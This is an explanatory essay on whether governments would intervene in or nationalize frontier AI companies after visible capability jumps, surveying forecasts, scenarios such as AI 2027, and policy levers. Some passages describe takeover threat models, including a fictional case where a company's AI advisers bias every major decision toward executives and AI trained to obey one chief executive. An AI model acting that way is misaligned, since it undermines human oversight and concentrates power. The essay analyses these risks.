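# Would visible jumps in AI capability lead governments to intervene in or nationalize AI companies?

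## What is being asked, and what counts as intervention?

A handful of private companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some people who study AI fear that one of these companies, or the few people who run it, could gain so much power from the technology that no other institution could restrain them. Others answer that any government would notice dramatic progress and regulate or seize the company well before it could dominate anyone. How likely such a concentration of power looks depends a good deal on whether that prediction is right. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists the ordinary response of regulators among the reasons power might stay dispersed. Voters, the press and officials all have power to lose, and they will defend it if they can tell what is happening.

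Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, argues in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026) that a state can no longer function as one if a private body can defeat it by force. He therefore expects any government, democratic or not, to try to take control of the most advanced AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, worries that by then the state might not be able to. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she describes a company that is a few months ahead of its rivals when AI starts to speed up AI research. Its lead could widen until the police and the army had to rely on the company's own AI to protect them from it. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, worries more about government control. He says in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026)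 that nobody is fit to oversee the building of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and he sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do it better than a company.

Seth Herd, who writes on AI safety, reports in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) that he has met many people in the field who are certain that government will not intervene in time to matter, and others who are equally certain that it will.

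Officials have at least shown that they can act. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order (the June 2026 directive) on two models from the developer Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide for 19 days, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. The US government now has the power and the will to stop a model from spreading, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), but no clear answer on who should make that decision or on what evidence.

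### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Today it includes the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which will drop out as better ones appear. It excludes specialized programs, such as one that only reads X-rays, however well they perform.

A visible capability jump is a marked advance in what AI can do that people outside the developer, including government officials, can see. For example, a company might announce a model that finds unknown flaws in most of the software that banks and power grids run on, and let outside experts confirm it. If the company told nobody and used the model only internally, the capability would be just as great, but governments would have nothing to react to.

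Private concentration means that a company or its leaders gain so much power through AI that other institutions cannot check them. In Cotra's example, the army and the police rely on one company's AI, which the company has trained to obey its chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command.

State concentration means that a government, or a few people within it, gains such power through AI. Patel's example is surveillance. He says the United States has 100 million CCTV cameras, far more than any agency has the staff to watch. Using an AI model to examine one frame from every camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year at the prices he quotes, and he expects that cost to fall tenfold each year.

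The two dangers both arise when a few people control the best AI. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats both company executives and government officials as potential coup leaders. It lists government centralization among the developments that could give so few people that control.

### Five links

The claim that a state would stop a runaway company combines five claims: a jump happens, officials see it, they choose to act, the action works, and it changes who holds power. Any one of these can be false while the others are true.

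AI might progress without any jump. Herd expects fairly steady improvement, and he thinks this helps governments because evidence will accumulate before the most powerful systems arrive. But steady improvement also means there is no particular day on which a minister has to decide something. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) raises this difficulty about AI that improves itself without human help, saying that nobody has a clear definition of when that process takes off and that it will not arrive as a single event.

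The jump could also happen where officials cannot see it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI internally, describes two incentives that work together. Companies want to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and they may also want to release less of what they have. The primer concludes that it may soon be too late for policy to reach this internal use.

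Officials who do see a jump may still not act. Smith suspects that governments have not regulated AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, as weapons because nobody has yet used one as a weapon. He thinks the world will recognize the danger after an attack. Such an attack could serve as a warning shot, an event that persuades people a larger danger is real before that danger arrives. If Smith is right, governments respond to harm rather than to capability alone, so a spectacular advance that hurt nobody might change little. The response may also depend on who in government sees the jump. Herd expects national security staff to understand the stakes earlier than elected politicians, who hold much of the authority to act on them.

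The action also has to work. An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute argues that controls on nuclear weapons have been somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. AI has no such physical bottleneck, its core techniques are well known, and a rival state can match the most advanced systems within months, so the essay expects that any attempt to confine the technology would steadily weaken. This is a strong objection to the idea that a government could keep a capability out of the world, but a weaker one to the idea that it could restrain one company on its own soil. Herd considers whether a company could resist by feigning compliance while hiding its progress, or by fighting in court, and thinks both would fail unless AI advanced very quickly.

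A government can intervene as it planned and still leave power with the wrong people. An 80,000 Hours guide describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that automates AI research in 2029. The US government notices the jump and, afraid of China, merges all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 those systems are biasing every major decision towards what the executives want. The guide also warns that closer oversight can make it easier for officials to grab power, even as it makes it harder for a company to do so.

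The five links need separate treatment because the whole chain can be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely to. If each link has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance (0.8^5). At 90 percent each, the chance is about 59 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probabilities.

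The chain also shows that Smith, Cotra and Patel disagree less directly than they seem to, and that Smith and Patel could both be right. Smith is talking mostly about whether states would choose to act, Cotra about whether they would notice in time and still be strong enough to act, and Patel about who would hold power afterwards.

### From a reporting rule to a national project

"Intervention" covers measures that have little in common except that a government takes them. The table sets them out in rough order of force.

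| Measure | What the state gains | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Information demands: the developer must report large training runs, test results or incidents | Knowledge of what exists and what is coming | Every decision about its models |
| Voluntary testing: the developer lets officials examine a model before release | Its own measurements, in place of the company's word | The right to refuse, and the decision to release |
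| Control over release and access | A veto over who may use a model, and when | Ownership, research, and use of the model in-house |
| Compelled contracts: the company must serve the state, or serve it first | Assured use of the best models | Ownership, payment and its other customers |
| Equity stakes | A share of the profits, and a say if the shares carry votes | Daily management and, under a minority stake, most of the shares |
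| Ownership | The models, the computers and all decisions about them | No independence; former owners may receive compensation |
| A national project | Command of all frontier development in the country | Smaller models, products built on the project's models, or a role inside it |

The order is only rough. Unlike a voluntary test, a reporting rule is legally binding, but testers get closer to the model. A non-voting stake brings in money but gives officials no say, while a veto over release can halt a product immediately without the state owning any shares. However, a release veto does not address the risks from unreleased models. Axios cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who notes that people inside a company can misuse such models and that the models can leak to adversaries. She would prefer officials to assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every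 quarter. This limit of the veto also matters to anyone worried about private concentration, because one of the dangers Cotra describes comes from a company that keeps its best AI to itself.

Some pressure would not appear in the table. Herd imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading company to say that their bosses would just like to follow its progress. They add that the request is unofficial and that they hope it never has to become official. No order compels the company to agree, but its lawyers can work out which statutes the government might use next.

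Nationalization, strictly defined, is a state taking ownership of a company or its assets. Soft nationalization is growing state control over privately owned companies through review, contracts, licences or access rules. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will take the softer route, in stages. Officials would first find out what the companies are doing, then gain a say over training and release, then bring the companies into classified and military work. They would seriously consider seizure only if they found these steps inadequate or a crisis broke out. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, likewise argues that nationalization rarely starts with the state taking property, and looks for its early stages in equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and companies' dependence on government orders.

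Even a national project, a single state-directed programme that absorbs or replaces a country's private frontier development, might not require seizing a company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government which monopolized the necessary computing power would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how this could work in a partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. After using the chips to train a frontier model, the project could sell them to licensed organisations. A developer outside the project could still build smaller models or adapt existing ones, but it would lack the chips to train a frontier model, even though no law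 would forbid it.

With a range this wide, a forecast that "governments will intervene" means little until the forecaster names a measure. The forecast is almost certain to come true if a reporting rule counts as intervention, but it could easily fail if only seizure counts. Most industries already report to some regulator without being considered nationalized. If the worry is a runaway company, the useful test is whether a measure would let officials stop a company that refused to stop. A reporting rule alone would not, although officials would struggle to use anything stronger without the information it provides.

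### Will they, and should they?

Whether states will intervene is a different question from whether they should, and writers often confuse the two. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in an essay on Anthropic that the United States would not tolerate a private company building a base of power outside its control. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, accepts that this may be a fair forecast of how powerful actors behave, but objects that the essay moves from predicting what will happen to saying what people ought to accept. Thompson rejects that reading. He told the talk show TBPN that he had not meant to call anything good or bad, and wished he had said so in the essay. By "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to those with power, not to himself, though the word is easily read as a moral judgment.

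Others keep the forecast and the recommendation separate, or offer only one of them. Smith explicitly moves from one to the other, predicting that no state will give up its monopoly on force and therefore recommending that AI companies submit to it. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, offers a forecast as a warning. Fortune (2026) quotes him as having told fellow technology bosses for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has voiced something closer to a wish. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that he has long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that he says he does not know what will happen. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recommends nationalization if investors lose confidence,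 which could happen without any jump in capability.

A paper's forecast can even conflict with its advice. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI. They expect governments to become more involved as AI becomes more important militarily and economically. But they judge a US national project unacceptably dangerous, and list an authoritarian power grab among the ways it could go wrong. They would prefer that states agree on the means to halt frontier development everywhere.

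Wiblin adds that a scale from "more government control" to "less" is too crude for judging what states should do, because so much depends on the terms and purpose of the control. He points out that a person can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

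## Why would a state take control of AI companies?

In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Like Smith, he thinks the state both will and should step in, but he says his main claim is about what will happen. He says that once officials understand what the companies are building, they will not leave it to a startup.

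### Aschenbrenner's project

Aschenbrenner's first reason is military. He expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, through superhuman hacking, new biological weapons, and drones stealthy enough to strike a country's nuclear forces before it can use them. He thinks a lead of a few months could then decide a war, and that officials would come to see AI as more like nuclear weapons than like the internet.

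Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies can protect advanced AI models from theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In 2024 he thought that China could promptly steal the leading companies' weights, and that a private company probably could not withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence even if it tried. Proper protection would mean vetting and constantly monitoring researchers, moving them into secure facilities and physically guarding the data centres. He considers security almost a sufficient reason on its own for a government project, and thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in the companies could help trigger one.

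Rivalry with China also gives him a reason to merge the companies. Competing companies are under pressure to rush, and one that paused to fix a safety problem would fall behind. A single project could pool the West's chips and researchers, build a lead over China and use part of that lead to work on safety. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* that putting computing power under one organization would bring larger training runs forward by about a year, even without much other help.

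Aschenbrenner also objects to leaving a chief executive in charge, which better security and shared chips would not change. He thinks an executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government without the company's staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. He trusts the restraints that democracies already place on their armies, such as courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. He argues that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", while these restraints have lasted for centuries.

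Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation might be enough if AI developed gradually, but would be too slow for the intelligence explosion he expects, in which AI automates AI research and makes a decade's progress in about a year. Leaders might then have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of an ambiguous safety test, just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights. He compares this to fighting a war, and is confident that a government would handle it better than startups, though not that it would handle it well.

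He uses the early response to Covid to explain why officials who are paying little attention to AI would suddenly act. In late February 2020, he recalls, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He expects the response to AI to be just as late, clumsy and dramatic. Covid is a good precedent for how fast governments can act, but a poor one for takeover, because American governments left hospitals and vaccine makers in private hands even as they closed businesses and spent trillions. The virus was also already killing people, whereas a new AI model may frighten experts without having hurt anyone.

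Aschenbrenner expects a national project closer to defence contracting than to expropriation, and the state would not need to own shares in the companies. They might relate to the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers. They would "voluntarily" agree to merge (his quotation marks). Congress would fund the project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm its key officials. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the emergency, companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. He notes that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess an assembled one, so his project would leave far more in private hands than is usual for a weapon of mass destruction.

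### The government in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes a more gradual response. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. According to Knowt's study notes on the scenario, the government's involvement starts small, with a quiet Pentagon contract in late 2026. In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's latest model, and AI becomes the White House's second-highest priority.

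The government goes much further in one of the scenario's endings, in which OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer. In a passage quoted by a commenter in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This law lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that serves an oversight committee of OpenBrain leaders and government officials. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, this gives the committee's members "power over the fate of humanity", which they happen to use mostly well.

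In the scenario, the government intervenes forcefully and the leading company comes out stronger, with its competitors gone and its executives sharing command with officials. A scenario cannot show that a real president would do this, but it does show that a state can act against AI companies without acting against the most powerful one.

Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who examined the scenario's models, instead expected government intervention to help delay the arrival of AI that could outdo human programmers. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions had been close to what happened.

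### A power the state cannot tolerate

Ben Thompson published *Anthropic and Alignment* on Stratechery in March 2026, just after the Pentagon had moved to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. His argument, which doesn't depend on spies or a race with China, begins with the claim that international law is meaningless because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. Nuclear weapons give a state that strength. He notes that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea.

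Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. If AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, a company that controls it has a power base to rival the military. In his view, Anthropic can therefore either accept a subordinate position and let Congress and the president decide how its models are used, or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

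Smith argues in Noahpinion that competition between AI companies would not remove a state's reason to take control, because several companies with a superintelligence each would be warlords, which no state could accept. He also points to American weapons law, under which a citizen may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. But private firms build the army's tanks, so a state can ban private possession of a weapon without owning the company that makes it.

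Parts of Thompson's essay don't fit his defence that he was only forecasting. He writes that he would rather the US government held such power than Amodei, and he closes by telling Anthropic to align itself with reality. The Birchtree blog post *What are you going to do, stop me?* calls this an argument "dressed up as analysis".

Birchtree's more important objection is that Thompson treats the executive's demands as law. Congress had passed no statute on the military use of AI, so the Pentagon was backing its own demand with threats rather than enforcing a decision by elected legislators. Gruber (2026), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, also notes the absence of Congress but is more sympathetic to Thompson. He reports that the journalist Nilay Patel called the column a "full-throated case for fascism", but he reads it as a case against letting corporations set defence policy. The objection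 weakens Thompson's claim to democratic legitimacy more than it weakens his forecast, because a president may well act without Congress, although courts can then block the action and a successor can reverse it.

Thompson's choice between submission and destruction also omits the simplest outcome, in which the government buys from another company. Smith quotes Dean Ball, a critic of the Pentagon's conduct, who agrees that a company probably should not impose policy limits on the military. Ball thinks the rational response was to cancel the contract and say publicly that such terms were unacceptable. Thompson himself acknowledges that the dispute might be ending as it should, with another supplier replacing Anthropic. The government loses this option only if one company is so far ahead that the military has no adequate substitute.

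The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. Thompson conceded on TBPN that model weights are harder to track than fissile material. Nuclear weapons also began as a government programme, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on equipment and can recover that money only by selling to everyone. Thompson compares them to early Intel, whose co-founder Bob Noyce agreed to sell chips to the government but not to design chips for it, because the government would never buy enough. A state that seized a frontier developer would therefore have to keep the company's commercial customers or pay for the equipment itself.

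Birchtree also objects that nobody has shown AI to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. This is a fair reason not to treat Anthropic as a nuclear power today, but it does not refute a forecast of what governments will do if AI becomes that dangerous.

Wiblin finds Thompson's general argument plausible, but sees little evidence that it drove the government in this case. If officials had decided that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, he says, they would have dealt with the whole industry, asked Congress for new powers and tried to keep researchers on their side. Instead they punished one company over contract terms and signed a deal with its competitor. The dispute shows that officials will use severe threats against an AI company, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a jump in capability would lead them to do so.

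### Executives who expect it

OpenAI's Sam Altman took questions on X during the same dispute. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". Futurism reports that he said nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Kevin Roose, a host of the podcast Hard Fork, worried that the dispute was an early dress rehearsal for nationalization.

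Altman was meanwhile promoting a milder form of state ownership. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Altman had privately suggested to officials that the government take an ownership stake. It is hard to tell whether a stake would be a first step towards control or a way to placate people who want more.

Alex Karp of Palantir has been much blunter, and he expects nationalization for different reasons. He told a technology conference in March 2026 that nationalization would follow if the industry took everyone's white-collar jobs and also defied the military, and that the left and right would agree on this one thing (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). Palantir sells the military software that relies on models such as Anthropic's, so a dispute that drives those models out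 of defence work would hurt the company directly.

By June, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund, and President Trump had said the government might take stakes too. Palantir CEO Alex Karp then told CNBC that full nationalization was probably coming. The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026) summarizes this as a prediction of full nationalization within two years. But in the quote it gives, which also appears in Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says Bernie Sanders Will Get Regret Only Wanting 50*, Karp said only that in two years people will no longer think Sanders progressive for wanting just 50 percent.

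In Karp's account, the pressure for a takeover comes from voters. A jump in capability that put millions of people out of work could create that pressure even if military leaders didn't see the new models as weapons. But angry voters might be satisfied with a tax, a public shareholding or protection for their jobs, none of which would put the state in charge of AI development.

### Control without ownership

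AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke introduced the term "soft nationalization" in 2024, partly in reply to Aschenbrenner. They agree with him that fears about national security will make the US government steadily more involved in frontier AI, but they do not expect it to take over the companies except as a last resort.

Cheng and Katzke see a political obstacle to nationalization, which is that American policymakers generally credit the country's technological lead to private competition. Policymakers have relied increasingly on private companies since the 1980s, and nationalization would require them to abandon that belief in an industry on which much of the economy depends. The companies' size is another obstacle. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when Cheng and Katzke wrote, and the chipmaker Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion. They could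 not see a legal and affordable way for the government to acquire a company like Nvidia. Taking only the AI divisions would be easier, but these are closely tied to the rest of each business, so they expected fierce legal and political resistance.

Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, which suggests that faith in free markets is a weaker barrier than Cheng and Katzke thought. Their point about size also matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not divisions of a larger corporation. It hardly applies to Aschenbrenner's joint venture, which could let every shareholder keep their shares. Cheng and Katzke describe him as predicting that the government will nationalize all frontier research, although he says that literal nationalization is unnecessary.

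Cheng and Katzke's best argument is that officials could get what they want more easily without taking ownership. They list thirteen groups of policy levers, most of which would not change who owns the company. The government could station permanent staff inside a company, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants, or require approval before a large training run. It could make key researchers hold security clearances, restrict their travel and classify their work. It could demand the ability to switch a model off. To influence management, it could appoint directors or take a golden share, which carries a veto over major decisions. Cheng and Katzke expect the government to combine such measures and add stronger ones as its worries grow.

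They illustrate this with three invented cases. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, and the United States restricts travel and places liaison officers in the companies. In 2029, intelligence agencies learn that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous drone swarms, and the United States responds with government seats on company boards, permits for advanced chips and a large military partnership. The state takes over a company only in the third case, set in 2035. A biotech startup finds that its AI system for vaccine research also makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses, so the government buys all of its shares and bans similar private research.

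In the startup example, the government can afford to buy the company, and officials want to stop its most dangerous work. A government that took over OpenAI or Google DeepMind, by contrast, would presumably want the work to continue, perhaps faster, and would need the engineers to stay.

Gradual control also takes time. The invented cases span eight years, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the critical period to last about one year. If he is right about the pace, a company could become too powerful to control while officials were still trying milder measures.

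### Is a single project inevitable?

In an appendix to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider three arguments that Western AGI development must eventually merge into one project. They find a merger plausible but not inevitable.

One economic argument is that training may become so expensive that only one developer can afford it. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs favour fewer projects, not necessarily one. Two projects that split the market evenly can both cover their costs if total revenue is at least twice the cost of training AGI. If training cost $100 billion and the market were worth $250 billion, two projects would earn $125 billion each and make a profit, while three would earn about $83 billion each and lose money. This assumes that competition does not reduce total revenue. A price war could cut revenue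 below $200 billion and leave room for only one project, though competition may also produce enough innovation to offset the cost of duplication. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly.

Another argument is that the leading project will automate its own research and pull so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Hadshar and Davidson take this risk very seriously but think that government intervention could prevent it and keep several projects going. A government could have outsiders oversee how the leader trains and uses its models. It could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Or it could make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best, which would limit how far ahead it could get. The government would have to act early for any of these measures to work.

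The last argument is that national security will force the government to centralize. Hadshar and Davidson agree that the government will very likely want to be heavily involved, but they point out that it could work with several companies through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. This directly answers Aschenbrenner, whose own example, Boeing, competes with Lockheed Martin for Pentagon contracts. Hadshar and Davidson show that the government has an alternative to centralizing, but not that officials would choose it, and they admit that they are not close to the US government.

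### Which premises need a takeover

If AI has decisive military value, a state will want assured access to the best models and will want to keep them from its enemies. Contracts and export controls can serve both aims. Boeing, for example, sells airliners freely but can sell stealth fighters only to the government. This approach suits AI imperfectly because a company that trains a model has the finished product. Private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but never hold a complete weapon, and there is no obvious way to apply that rule to AI unless the state controls the computers on which the model runs. Military value may therefore justify state custody of weights and data centres, which goes far beyond ordinary regulation but stops short of owning the company.

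Weak security justifies guards, vetting and compulsory standards. It justifies a takeover only if companies would remain insecure even with the intelligence agencies' help, and Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects. State control would not solve the whole problem either. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a national project that relied on existing supply chains would risk equipping its most sensitive data centres with components that China had tampered with.

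Epoch estimates that pooling chips would gain the United States a year. Rivalry with China is a reason to pool them if that year is worth more than what the country would lose by ending competition between its companies. The government could also direct chips to one developer without changing who owns it, as the president does in *AI 2027*.

Thompson's premise that a state will not tolerate an independent power requires only that the state have final authority over AI companies. If officials could shut down a company's models and the company could not stop them, it would not be independent in his sense, no matter who owned it.

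The case for direct command depends most on AI advancing quickly. Officials with several years could try a weak measure and adopt a stronger one if it failed, but with only one year they might need to give orders themselves, because a new rule could be out of date before it took effect. Aschenbrenner and Herd disagree most about whether a rapid intelligence explosion will happen, and Herd expects fairly steady progress. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, his joint venture could give the state the authority it would need over the work during the emergency without a transfer of ownership.

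### Forecasts not yet due

Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way by "late 26/27/28", a period that has only just begun. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of his predictions up to 21 May 2026, shows that most of the technical predictions it examined had come true, gained support or were on course. His political predictions had done much worse. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create a project. The June 2026 directive came after the scorecard, but it restricted access to two models and did not put anyone's research under state direction. This gap counts somewhat against Aschenbrenner, who ties the government's response to progress in AI, but it is weak evidence because he also said that the government would be late.

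In *AI 2027*, the theft that alarms the White House happens in February 2027, and the merger of the companies' computing power comes later. The same team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its expectations for AI progress have moved slightly earlier. Karp's two-year forecast, which runs to June 2028, is for a change of opinion on the left. He gave no date for nationalization itself.

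Cheng and Katzke set no deadline for soft nationalization, and their list of levers is so broad that almost any new federal rule on AI would seem to confirm their prediction. They predict more clearly that full takeover will remain a last resort. A seizure while milder measures were still available would be evidence against that. Thompson's forecast also has no date. It applies once AI is powerful enough to rival the US military, and in March 2026 he thought models were obviously not that powerful yet.

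## Would officials notice a jump in time to act?

Officials might not notice a jump in AI capability, although most people who expect the state to step in assume that someone in government will learn what a company has built. A company could keep its best model secret, progress could come in steps too small to alarm anyone, or officials could see public evidence and not understand it. Making companies disclose more would help against secrecy but do little to help officials understand the evidence.

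### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when that is costly.

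If companies kept their strongest models internal, that might protect the public from misuse, but outsiders would lose the easiest way to learn what a model can do, which is using it. Mills describes a proposal for companies to sell products for business, science and mathematics without releasing the frontier model behind them. Officials could then test the products but would have to rely on the company's account of what the model itself can do.

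Anthropic uses a model it has no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company disclosed in its August risk report that staff used "Model 2" heavily for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data. The model appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, the company's best at the time, though the improvement was smaller than the one Mythos had brought earlier in the year. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. An official who read the report would have learned that Model 2 existed but not how much better it was, and Anthropic itself was unsure of the size of the improvement.

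Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects much stricter secrecy. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay, he predicted that a company with AGI would by default hide it for months while using it to automate research. A few people at the company, and perhaps some in the executive branch, would decide whether to trust it. He thinks this would make humans more likely to lose control of AI and a small group more likely to take power. In his account, the White House might well know about the system, but it would be hidden from Congress, the courts and the press, the institutions that could stop a president and a chief executive from using it together.

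Total secrecy looks hard to maintain. People who know about the companies' internal debates have already talked to the press, and some uses of unreleased models have become public. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models were behind some of the year's worst safety incidents. Officials can learn from the news that companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. They are more likely to lack the details needed to justify an order, such as what a model can do, who has access to it and how soon its successor will be ready.

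### Why the gap could widen

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90 percent. Writing code is only part of research, so the share of research and development that Claude leads is a more informative measure. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 percent in February.

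The best outside estimate of the effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at the company, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measurement behind this judgment. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

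METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but the result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

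Faster research widens the gap between internal and public models even if companies release models as promptly as before. Suppose a company needs four months to test a new model and build its safeguards, so the public is always four months behind the company's best model. If research then doubles in speed, the same delay leaves the public behind by what used to be eight months of progress. The gap would grow further if stronger models need longer safety work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. In that case, even a short delay before release could hide an enormous advance.

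### Progress with no moment of alarm

Close observers with no wish to hide anything also struggle to tell when progress has sped up. Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026, only two months after its previous top model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought Mythos might mark the start of an acceleration, but concluded that it was too early to tell, because it was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump.

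A formal threshold doesn't remove the difficulty. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less firm in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. If a law had required officials to act at a factor of two, their decision would have depended on a difference of 0.03 in a quantity that nobody can measure to within 0.3.

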